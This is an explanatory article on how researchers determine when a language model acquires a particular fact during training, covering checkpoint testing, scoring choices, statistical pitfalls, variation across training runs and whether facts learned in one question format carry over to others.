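# Tracking when a language model learns a specific fact during training

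## What does it mean for a model to have learned a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It acquires facts, such as the capital of France, through training rather than from people entering them one by one. Training is a long process in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. At some point in this process, a model that could not supply a given fact becomes able to. Researchers try to find that point, mostly by saving copies of the model during training and testing each one. They do this partly out of scientific interest and partly for practical reasons, since a developer may want to know early that a model has picked up something false, private or dangerous.

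A fact here is a statement that links a subject to an object by a relation, such as (France, capital, Paris). These facts are suitable for tracking learning because their short answers are easy to mark right or wrong.

### From a sentence to an answer

Suppose the training text states one fact about an invented composer, (Ilse Varnholt, hometown, Tromsø), in the sentence "Ilse Varnholt grew up in Tromsø." Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Ilse Varnholt grew up in", a model that has not yet trained on any text about her will spread the probability over many towns. Tromsø, treated here as one token, might get a probability of 1 in 10,000. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, called the log probability. It is about −9.2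 here, would be about −0.7 at a probability of 1 in 2, and reaches zero at certainty.

The sentence reaches the model as a tiny part of a batch, the text that the model processes at once. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes research models trained on batches of 1,024 stretches of text, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 2.1 million tokens in all. The Varnholt sentence would make up roughly one part in 200,000 of such a batch. For every parameter, the training algorithm calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the true next tokens across the whole batch more probable, and it adjusts the parameters slightly accordingly. One such update is a training step. Among many other effects, this step will normally make Tromsø a somewhat more likely continuation of Varnholt's name. The next step uses different text, which will almost certainly not mention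 her and may undo some of that increase.

When a user later types "Which town does Ilse Varnholt come from?", the model has no document to look up. The parameters alone determine the answer, and Tromsø ranks first only if past updates have made it more probable than Oslo, Bergen and every other candidate.

Pythia's full training run repeats the training step 143,000 times. The first stage of training for Olmo 3, a newer model, repeats it 1,413,814 times, judging by the list of saved copies in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). A saved copy of a model's parameters is called a checkpoint. Loading a checkpoint restores the model as it was at that step, so researchers can ask it questions.

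Training also has stages. Pretraining comes first and takes longest. During it, the model learns to predict the next token of general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model answer questions instead of continuing them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent sequence in full: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to get the model used to long documents, and finally several rounds of fine-tuning. For the version with 32 billion parameters, everything before fine-tuning took about 47 days, and fine-tuning took about nine. The Varnholt sentence could appear in any of these stages.

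### How a model retrieves a fact

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called its activations. Attention components carry information from one token's position to another's, while feed-forward components work on one position at a time.

On the usual account of recall, early attention layers combine the parts of the subject's name at its last token, so that "Ilse" and "Varnholt" are represented as one person. Feed-forward layers then add attributes of that person, such as her profession and hometown. Later attention layers select the attribute needed to complete the prompt and move it to the position where the model makes its prediction.

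Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which cut attention links inside two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Cutting the link to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. The paper found the final extraction step in about 70% of predictions, so the account is a good approximation but incomplete. The selection is also imprecise. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention components extract a subject's attributes whatever the question, such as "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for his country.

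### Four meanings of "knows"

Researchers have not agreed on what it takes for a language model to know a fact. A common test, which Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, has the model fill a gap, as in "The capital of Germany is __". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that models can fill the gap differently when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and that it is unclear what a model knows if it places Lionel Messi at Inter Miami but not in Miami.

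At least four different things can pass for knowing where Ilse Varnholt grew up.

| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Reproduces a training sentence | It continues "Ilse Varnholt grew up in" with "Tromsø" |
| Answers a reworded question | It answers "Which town does the composer Varnholt come from?" |
| Uses the fact in a further inference | It answers "Did Varnholt grow up north of the Arctic Circle?" |
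| Holds information that it does not state | It answers "Oslo", but a classifier fitted to its activations ranks Tromsø first |

A model that can recite a sentence stating a fact may still fail to answer a question about that fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models memorised the text but scored close to zero on the questions. Larger models and longer training did not help. Training on several differently worded biographies per person, or even on the same sentences in shuffled order, helped a great deal. Allen-Zhu and Li found that without this variation, the model ties an attribute to all the surrounding words rather than to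 the person's name, which is all that a question supplies.

That failure depends on how the models are trained, though. When pretraining itself included questions about half of the people, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest, who still had one biography each.

A model that answers the question correctly may still be unable to do anything further with the fact. Suppose it has also learned that Varnholt's husband is the painter Tomas Reck. Answering "Where did Tomas Reck's wife grow up?" requires both facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on similar pairs of invented facts. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and combined them well when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. Models could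 combine an invented fact with one from pretraining, however, so a model might answer the question about the Arctic Circle but not the one about the husband, which means that using a fact involves several abilities.

The wording of the training text also matters. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They marked the answers both strictly and leniently, with the lenient score giving credit for any reply that contained the fact, even if it didn't answer the question. After training on one repeated statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one. After training on 24 varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. A model trained on the repeated statement might well state how Zorvathine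 behaves in the cold but still give bad advice on melting it.

A model can fail the test in the last row of the table while passing the others. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single linear map could get from a subject's activations to the right object. This worked for some relations, but for many others the map did not recover the object even though the model predicted it correctly. Since the model produces the answer, the information must be in the network in some form, so such a failure shows a limit of the probe. A researcher who relied on that probe would record Varnholt's hometown as missing from the model even if the model answered every question about it.

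The opposite case, in which a model holds information about a fact but doesn't give the answer, matters more for detecting a fact early. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition of knowledge that covers both what a model states and what it does not. Each question has a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and the model's knowledge is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If Tromsø outscores Oslo, Bergen and Turku but not Hamburg, the model's knowledge of the fact is 3/4. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a classifier that reads its activations. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the classifier found more knowledge than any output-based score, by a relative 40% on average, with 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the right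 answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier had learned from different facts than those in the test, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

When a model learns a fact therefore depends on the test. In a single run, the model might get the completion right at step 30,000, answer the reworded question at step 45,000 and never make the inference, while a classifier might detect Tromsø before step 30,000. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) calls the first checkpoint at which a fact passes a stated test its emergence step, so a single fact can have several.

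### The models that researchers can study

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied when learning happens in RoBERTa, an earlier language model that predicts hidden words anywhere in a sentence rather than the next word. To get checkpoints, they repeated the pretraining themselves, with a million updates on 205 gigabytes of text, and saved about 62 copies of the model along the way.

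The model learned linguistic knowledge quickly. On tests where a classifier had to recover parts of speech and similar labels from the activations, 97% of the overall improvement came within the first 20% of training. Scores on most of the factual and commonsense measures took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best value, and fluctuated more along the way. Many of the reasoning tests showed no stable learning. These curves are averages over many test items, so the factual scores could rise slowly even if the model learned each fact suddenly, at a different time.

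Few groups can afford to repeat a large training run to study it. To connect a change in the model with the sentence that caused it, a researcher needs both checkpoints and a record of when the model was trained on that sentence. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for this sort of work. Its 16 models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on their data in the same order. Each has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps. By the researchers' count, comparable model families offered between one and 30. They also published a tool that shows the contents of the batch at any step, so searching for Varnholt's name would find the exact updates that involved her.

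Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) chose the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models for *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* because the developers had released the checkpoints, the batch data and the internal state of the training algorithm. These let them restart pretraining partway through and insert their own passages, including one about an invented government of Mars. At every training step, they tested the model separately on exact wording, on paraphrases and on combining several sentences. Ettinger and colleagues have since released every stage, checkpoint and data point of Olmo 3, which they contrast with "open-weight" models, whose developers publish only the final parameters.

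Even when everything about a model's training is public, we can only roughly date when it learned a fact. Neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, and a model could learn and forget a fact between them. Studies also skip checkpoints to save compute. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) tested only seven of Pythia's checkpoints in most of its experiments. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a recent successor to the RoBERTa study, covers nine models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families with about 20 checkpoints each.

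With this material, researchers can ask about a single fact what Liu and colleagues asked about whole categories. They can ask when the model acquires the fact, by a stated test, how gradually it does so, and whether it retains the fact. Developers can also ask whether they could notice a model learning a hazardous fact in time to act. A hazardous fact is a piece of technical information that would materially help someone cause serious harm.

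## How is one fact followed from checkpoint to checkpoint?

To find when a model learned a fact, a researcher tests a series of checkpoints on it and looks for the first one whose answers are good enough. Elhelo and colleagues did this for 230 facts in a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, and repeated it in one with 32 billion. Their procedure involves most of the choices a researcher has to make in such a study.

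### From a fact to a date

The researchers first chose facts with one short answer. Their list covers capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, the home cities of companies and the instruments of musicians. It leaves out countries with several official languages, because more than one answer would be correct. They also kept only facts that the finished model could retrieve in at least one question format. This suited their purpose, but a study that starts from such a list will miss any fact that the model learned and then lost for good.

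Next they wrote ten differently worded prompts for each relation and format. For questions with four options, they put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that a preference for one position would not be mistaken for knowledge. Testing one fact this way takes 40 prompts at each checkpoint, or 4,000 over the 100 checkpoints they tested from the first stage of training.

For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the first token of the correct answer, and corrected it for chance. A model that knows nothing about France will still give Paris a probability of about 25% when it has four options, and will give "true" about 50% when it has to judge a statement. The correction puts both on one scale:

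corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer and c is the chance level. Guessing gives a score of 0 and certainty gives 1. For an open question, c is close to zero, so the score is approximately p.

Elhelo and colleagues then averaged the corrected scores over the paraphrases and counted the fact as known when the average exceeded 0.6. A corrected score of 0.6 corresponds to a raw probability of 0.70 with four options and 0.80 with two.

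The emergence step can now have a formal definition. Suppose a researcher tests checkpoints saved at training steps t₁, t₂, and so on up to tₙ, and s(f, tₖ) is the average corrected score of fact f at step tₖ. For a threshold θ, the emergence step is

E(f) = the smallest tₖ for which s(f, tₖ) > θ

If no checkpoint passes, E(f) is infinite. Each question format has its own emergence step.

The 0.6 threshold is arbitrary. Elhelo and colleagues also tried 0.4 and 0.8 and reached similar conclusions, although 0.8 yielded only about two-thirds as many cases. They were comparing the order in which facts passed in different formats, and changing the threshold has little effect on that order. The date assigned to a single fact depends more on the threshold. A slowly rising score may cross 0.4 tens of thousands of steps before it crosses 0.8, so a researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the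 curve can largely pick the date.

### What each score leaves out

Researchers also have to choose what to score. Suppose a model gives the following invented probabilities after the prompt "Ilse Varnholt grew up in", and Oslo is the most likely wrong answer at every checkpoint.

| Training step | Probability of Tromsø | Probability of Oslo | Exact answer | Log probability of Tromsø | Margin over Oslo |
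|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | Wrong | −9.2 | −3.0 |
| 40,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Wrong | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| 60,000 | 0.15 | 0.18 | Wrong | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| 80,000 | 0.30 | 0.12 | Right | −1.2 | +0.9 |

The exact-answer score is the easiest to explain, but it is the same at the first three checkpoints even though Tromsø became 1,500 times more probable between them. It also depends on how answers are marked, since a strict program might reject "tromsø" or an answer that begins with "Well". Elhelo and colleagues scored exact answers in another part of their study, where they accepted differences in spacing and capitals and looked for the answer within the next three tokens.

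Multiple choice is more likely to detect partial knowledge, but the result depends heavily on the wrong options. If the alternatives to Tromsø are Lima, Lagos and Osaka, the model in the table would probably pick Tromsø at step 40,000. If they include Oslo, it would not do so until step 80,000. Elhelo and colleagues drew their wrong options at random from the other answers in the same list, so the options for a question about France might be Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia. A model could answer that question correctly by associating France with French-sounding names.

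A model might also fail because it can't yet handle the format. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that models with up to a billion parameters performed at chance on standard multiple-choice questions. They therefore also scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, did the same with 16,239 questions and adjusted each probability for the answer's length. Without the adjustment, long answers would be at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

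Log probability picks up changes that both of these scores miss, but it can also rise for reasons other than the model learning the fact. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000, the log probability of Tromsø rises by 5.3, while its margin over Oslo rises by only 0.7. Most of the gain comes from the model learning that the answer is likely to be a Norwegian town, which makes Oslo more probable too. Scoring only the first token, as Elhelo and colleagues did, can also be misleading. "New Delhi" and "New York" may well start with the same token, so a high score for the capital of India could mean that the model is about to give the wrong city.

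The margin is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer. It is positive exactly when the correct answer ranks first, and a negative margin shows how far the model is from that point. Su and colleagues analysed the margin separately from accuracy because it can grow without changing the top answer. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, they found that margins grew faster late in training for answers whose probability varied more between models trained on web text from different years. This variation had almost no relation to whether the final answer was right.

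The margin ignores how probable the answers are overall. A model that gives Tromsø a probability of 0.0003 and every other town 0.0001 has a positive margin of 1.1, but it has barely learned where Varnholt grew up. The margin over realistic wrong answers is probably still the best single score for dating when a model learns a fact, as long as the researcher also reports the probability of the right answer.

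### Lucky passes

A model tested at many checkpoints is likely to answer correctly at least once by luck. If it guesses at random on a question with four options, it fails at any one checkpoint with probability 3/4. The probability that it fails at all of ten checkpoints is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%, so it passes at least once with probability 94%. Over 100 checkpoints, a pass is practically certain. A researcher who treated the first correct answer as the emergence step would therefore find one for almost every fact, including facts that appear nowhere in the training text.

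Paraphrases help a great deal if the guesses are independent. Suppose the rule is that the model must answer at least eight of ten paraphrases correctly. The probability of doing so by guessing is the sum of three terms:

- exactly eight right: 45 × (1/4)⁸ × (3/4)² ≈ 0.039%
- exactly nine right: 10 × (1/4)⁹ × (3/4) ≈ 0.003%
- all ten right: (1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001%

Together they make about 0.04% at one checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints, the probability of at least one false pass is about 4%.

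But the guesses are not independent, because all ten prompts contain the same name and options, and the same parameters answer them all. If a model has no information about Varnholt but associates her name with northern Europe, it may choose Tromsø over Lima in every wording. It may also favour whichever town its training text mentions most. If all ten answers always agree, the ten paraphrases provide no more information than one question, and the chance of a false pass at each checkpoint is back to 25%.

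Even occasional agreement among the answers makes a false pass much more likely. Suppose the ten answers move together at only one checkpoint in ten and are independent at the rest. The chance of a false pass is then about 2.5% at an average checkpoint, and the chance of at least one over 100 checkpoints is 92%, compared with 4% if the guesses were always independent.

Still, a single prompt is not enough, because its wording has a large effect on the score. Elhelo and colleagues split the variation in their log scores into parts due to the fact, the question format, the combination of the two, and the wording. At the end of the first stage of training, wording accounted for 19% of the variation and the fact for 10%. In the finished model, wording accounted for 39% and the fact for 35%. A date from one prompt could therefore easily be when the model learned to handle that wording, not when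 it learned the fact.

Instead of assuming independence, a researcher can measure the rate of false passes directly by giving the model the same prompts about invented people whose names appear nowhere in its training text. If the model passes the test for 5% of these people at some point in the run, the test's false-pass rate is roughly 5% for similar names. Where a record of the training batches exists, as it does for Pythia, the researcher can also test checkpoints from before the model trained on any text about Varnholt. If the model names Tromsø at one of those checkpoints, it has guessed or inferred the answer.

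### First pass or lasting pass

Even if the pass is genuine, the researcher knows only that the score crossed the threshold somewhere between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that passed. Statisticians call this interval censoring. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the checkpoints that Elhelo and colleagues tested were about 14,000 steps apart, or nearly 60 billion tokens of text. If the crossing is equally likely to have happened anywhere in that gap, guessing the midpoint would be off by about 3,500 steps on average and 7,000 at most. Reporting "between steps 70,000 and 84,000" is therefore more honest than reporting "at step 84,000".

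If there are more checkpoints within the interval, the researcher can narrow it by testing the middle one, then the middle one of whichever half contains the change. Four tests reduce an interval of 16,000 steps to 1,000, the usual spacing of Pythia's checkpoints. This method assumes that the model goes from failing to passing only once. If the model passes, fails and passes again within the interval, the search will find one of these changes but won't reveal the others.

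Facts sometimes lapse, passing at one checkpoint and failing at a later one. Elhelo and colleagues excluded 62 of their 1,380 combinations of fact and format in the smaller model, and 59 of 1,410 in the larger one, because the fact had passed in another format but no longer passed in any by the time of the comparison. They checked only where lapses affected the analysis, so these figures don't give an overall rate. A lapse may be forgetting, or just a score fluctuating around the threshold.

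One response is to replace the first pass with a lasting pass, which is the earliest checkpoint from which the model passes every test of the fact until the end of the run. This removes most lucky passes early in training, but it can date the fact much too late. Suppose a model learns a fact at the 40th of 100 checkpoints and from then on passes the test 95% of the time. The first-pass rule will date the fact to checkpoint 40 or very soon after. The model has only about a 4% chance of passing all 61 tests from checkpoint 40 onward, and on average the lasting-pass rule will date the fact to around checkpoint 83. The error grows with the number of checkpoints, since each one is another chance to fail.

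The lasting-pass rule is also weak near the end of the run. A model that guesses among four options passes at the final checkpoint a quarter of the time, and the rule counts each of these passes as lasting. The rule also requires results from the rest of the run, so nobody can use it to raise an alarm during training.

A compromise is to require a fixed number of passes in a row. A model guessing at random on one four-option question has a 0.1% chance of passing five times in a row from any given checkpoint, and about a 7% chance of doing so somewhere in a run of 100. Requiring passes on several paraphrases as well would make the test much stricter. These figures assume that checkpoints are independent, but neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters, so a lucky preference for Tromsø could easily last for five of them. Reporting the first pass, the lasting pass and any lapses between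 them takes one more line and shows readers how much the date depends on the rule.

### Noise between checkpoints

Most measurements of noise come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, not single facts. Heineman and colleagues found that the accuracy of billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. On 1,000 questions, that would be a net difference of 17 correct answers between the best and worst checkpoints. Many more individual answers could have changed, because a gain on one question cancels a loss on another.

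To compare benchmarks, they divided signal by noise. The signal is the largest difference between the final scores of any two models in a group, and the noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, both relative to the average score. Replacing accuracy with bits per byte raised this ratio from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge and from 27.9 to 61.8 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability, divided by the number of bytes in the answer. For example, "Tromsø" takes up seven bytes, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 is 13.3 bits, or 1.9 bits per byte.

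These ratios show how well a score separates better models from worse ones, but they don't show whether a model knows a fact. In the Varnholt table, for example, a smooth score rises before the model prefers the right town. Smooth scores also affect whether learning looks gradual or sudden.

Averaging over checkpoints also reduces noise. Heineman and colleagues tested how often small models ranked pairs of training datasets in the same order as larger models did. Averaging the scores of the final checkpoints raised this agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of 30 benchmarks, though it changed most individual benchmarks by less than a point. But averaging makes it harder to date when a fact was learned, because an average over the latest five checkpoints reacts late to a sudden change and spreads it over the whole window. If the checkpoints are 14,000 steps apart, the window covers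 56,000 steps.

### Choosing better questions

Adding questions does not always reduce noise. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 selected MMLU subjects together had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole benchmark. Another study had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, took selection further with a method from educational testing. They modelled the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

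logistic(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θᵢ is the model's ability (unrelated to the threshold θ above), bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They estimated difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 existing models. They then tested each checkpoint adaptively, using its answers so far to choose the next question that would reveal the most about its ability. This favours questions with high discrimination whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

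The noise measure adds up all the rises and falls of a score from one checkpoint to the next and divides by the net change over the run. A perfectly steady climb gives a value of about 1. With 100 questions, the average value was 19.8 when they were chosen at random and 6.1 when the adaptive method chose them. With ten questions, the averages were 29.0 and 10.7. The adaptive method also chose fewer mislabelled questions from MMLU, averaging 0.01 per 100 compared with 0.75 for random selection.

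This is a big improvement for measuring a model's general ability, but it doesn't carry over directly to a single fact. The method needs a large pool of questions and the results of many other models, and no other model has trained on the sentence about Varnholt. It also uses different questions at different checkpoints, so a given fact might be tested at one checkpoint and never again. A researcher can still borrow the idea of discrimination, which is how well a prompt separates models that have the fact from models that don't. A prompt that gets "Tromsø" from both kinds of model, or from neither, only adds noise and should be dropped. However, the researcher should select the wordings on a separate set of facts, because keeping the prompts on which Varnholt scores best would make her emergence step earlier.

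### Variation between training runs

These errors all concern one training run. If a developer trained the same model again with a different random seed, the model might learn the fact at a different time or not at all. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, usually the initial parameters and the order of the text.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine further versions of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a given size, the runs reached similar accuracy, apart from two outliers among the largest models. But they often got there with different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two runs agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000,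 fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Two runs with the same benchmark score can therefore differ on more than a third of the individual items.

The early peak in agreement probably has little to do with knowledge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities from five runs of each of these models. The runs became more alike between about steps 16 and 256, when they were mostly learning how common each token is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest never did. Runs differed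 most on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they agreed less at the end of training than before it began. This makes it harder to date when a model learns a fact, since the answer to a factual question is usually a name, and often a rare one.

Larger models may vary less between runs, but the evidence is mixed. In a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, still differed widely in accuracy between seeds, even when the data order stayed the same. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, although their scores on a grammar test had a spread of 1.6 points. Fine-tuning runs also vary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between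 runs of one recipe with different seeds was roughly twice the error that studies usually quote.

A single run can give some indication of how much results vary between runs. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders, and found that the benchmarks with the most noise between late checkpoints also varied most between runs. The R² values were 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This helps in choosing benchmarks, but it does not give an error bar for when a model learned a specific fact.

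*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) comes closer by estimating the noise for each question. The researchers took ten checkpoints from each of eight runs of the 410-million-parameter model and measured how far each run's probability for the correct answer was from the average of all runs at the same checkpoint. They then pooled the results over the ten checkpoints, which assumes that the noise stays about the same throughout training. That assumption is doubtful for a fact, because the runs all give it a low probability before any of them has learned it and a high one after they all have. The runs will differ most in between, so a pooled figure is likely to understate the noise around the emergence step.

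None of these studies compares when individual facts emerge across seeds, and Elhelo and colleagues had one run of each model. A new seed normally changes the order of the text, so the Varnholt sentence might come up at step 12,000 in one run and step 90,000 in another. The two emergence steps would then differ widely even if the model learned the fact equally fast both times. To compare runs fairly, a researcher would have to keep the data order fixed or count steps from the first exposure.

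## Does a fact learned for one kind of question show up in others?

Elhelo and colleagues tested whether a language model that can retrieve a fact for one kind of question can also retrieve it for every other kind it knows how to answer. This would be true if models stored each fact in a single entry, as a database does, and it would then hardly matter which question a researcher used to date the learning of a fact. They tested their 230 facts, which cover five relations, using six question formats. Three formats require the model to produce the answer, and three require it to judge answers that the prompt supplies.

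### A deadline for each fact

A fair test has to allow for formats that the model can't handle yet. Elhelo and colleagues therefore counted a format as usable from the first checkpoint at which the model passed on at least 25% of the facts. Their rule is

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, t̄), E(·, t))

E(f, t) is the emergence step of fact f in format t, E(f, t̄) is the earliest emergence step of the same fact in any other format, and E(·, t) is the step at which format t becomes usable. The model should retrieve the fact in format t no later than the step on the right-hand side, when it can both retrieve the fact in some other format and handle format t.

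Suppose the model first retrieves France's capital at step 85,000, by completing a sentence. (The steps given here for single facts are invented, but those for question formats are real.) The model becomes able to answer multiple-choice questions at step 99,000, so the rule predicts that it can retrieve the capital in that format by then. If it picks Paris from four options at step 99,000, the case is consistent with the rule.

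Now suppose the model first retrieves Kenya's capital by multiple choice, at step 99,000. Completion has been usable since step 70,000, so the deadline is again 99,000. If the model can't complete "The capital city of Kenya is" until step 283,000, the case breaks the rule.

The researchers applied this to 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from early pretraining to the finished chat model. They could test the rule on 1,031 of the 1,380 combinations of fact and format. Most of the others didn't qualify because the fact had appeared in that format first, or because the model could no longer handle the format when the deadline came. The fact missed its deadline in 47.9% of the testable cases, compared with 50.3% of 1,074 cases in the 32-billion-parameter model.

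| Format | Example | Usable from step | Facts that met the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?" with two options | 868,000 | 41.9% |
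| True or false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | Long-document stage | 65.3% |

Facts transferred much more often from producing formats than from judging formats. When a fact had appeared in one of the three producing formats, it met the deadline in other formats, excluding true-or-false questions, 40% to 90% of the time. When it had appeared in a judging format, the range was only 3% to 42%. Completion was the best source, at 62% to 94%. Rates for true-or-false questions were high from every source, probably because these questions became usable so late that the model had had most of its training to learn the facts.

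### One copy or several?

A missed deadline doesn't prove that the model stores the fact separately for each format. A fact learned one checkpoint late counts the same as one never learned, and a format counts as usable even while the model still fails it on up to three-quarters of the facts. The model might have a single copy of each fact, with some copies stronger than others. A weak copy might be enough to pick Nairobi from four options but not to produce it unprompted. The fact would then miss its deadline for completion and become usable there only after further training strengthened the copy. This would also explain why facts carry over better from producing to judging, which Elhelo and colleagues suggest requires less knowledge.

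They tried to rule out a simple version of this account, in which a score depends only on the strength of the fact and the ease of the format. If these two effects just added up, no combination of fact and format would do unexpectedly well or badly. But specific combinations of the two accounted for about 4% of the variation early in pretraining, 10% at the end of its first stage and 23% in the finished model.

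That is evidence against the simplest single-copy model, but 23% probably overstates how much knowledge is specific to a format. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, strong and weak facts may both score near the maximum in an easy format but still differ in a hard one. The calculation would count this as an effect of the combination of fact and format. The random choice of wrong options could have a similar effect, because a fact with unusually tempting wrong options would score lower only in the judging formats.

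In the larger model, the failure rate also depended on the threshold. It fell to 33.5% at the strictest threshold, though on fewer cases. In the smaller model, about half of the cases failed at every threshold the researchers tried.

### Searching for the components behind an answer

The second half of the paper looks for a physical cause in four finished models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. For each fact in each format, an algorithm learned a mask, which is an on–off setting for every attention head and every neuron in the feed-forward layers (the small units that make up those components). It searched for a small set of components with three properties:

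- **Necessary.** Switching the components off lowers the probability of "Paris" to chance.
- **Sufficient.** The researchers replace "France" in the prompt with a meaningless string such as "xx", then paste in these components' activations from a run on the intact prompt. The model answers "Paris" again.
- **Specific.** Neither intervention affects other countries in the same format, or France in other formats.

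The search found such sets across models and relations. For official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, switching off a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts and formats changed by at most 8%. Pasting in the activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost with the meaningless string. These results come from wordings not used in the search, so the search did not simply fit its masks to particular prompts.

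At first the algorithm had to choose different components for each format, but the sets it chose barely overlapped even without that requirement. On average, 5% of the neurons chosen for either of two formats of the same fact were chosen for both.

Elhelo and colleagues infer that models encode a fact at least partly by format. They found neither of the effects they would expect if a model had one store of facts and a separate mechanism for reading them out in each format. In that case, switching off a readout mechanism should harm every fact in that format, and switching off the store should harm the fact in every format.

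This reply shows that the masks did not select a shared store, but one could still exist elsewhere in the network. The search penalised any mask that damaged the same fact in other formats, so it would have avoided components that held Paris for all of them. It may instead have found links that carry the fact from a common store to one type of answer. The sufficiency test can't exclude this, because the pasted activations come from a run in which the whole network has processed the word "France", so the selected components may only be passing on what earlier layers retrieved. There may also be a small shared core, since the selected sets overlapped by only 5%, but random sets from the same layers overlapped by just 0.4%.

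The distinction between storage and readout matters little for Elhelo and colleagues, since a link that serves only one fact already encodes which fact it serves. It matters a lot for dating when a model learns a fact. If all formats share a store, the fact could be in the model long before the link to a particular format forms, whereas if each format has its own store, there may be nothing to find until training has built that store. A more direct test would be to search for components whose removal damages one fact in every format but spares all other facts. Running the search on checkpoints would also help, because the order in which these components developed can't be determined from masks of finished models.

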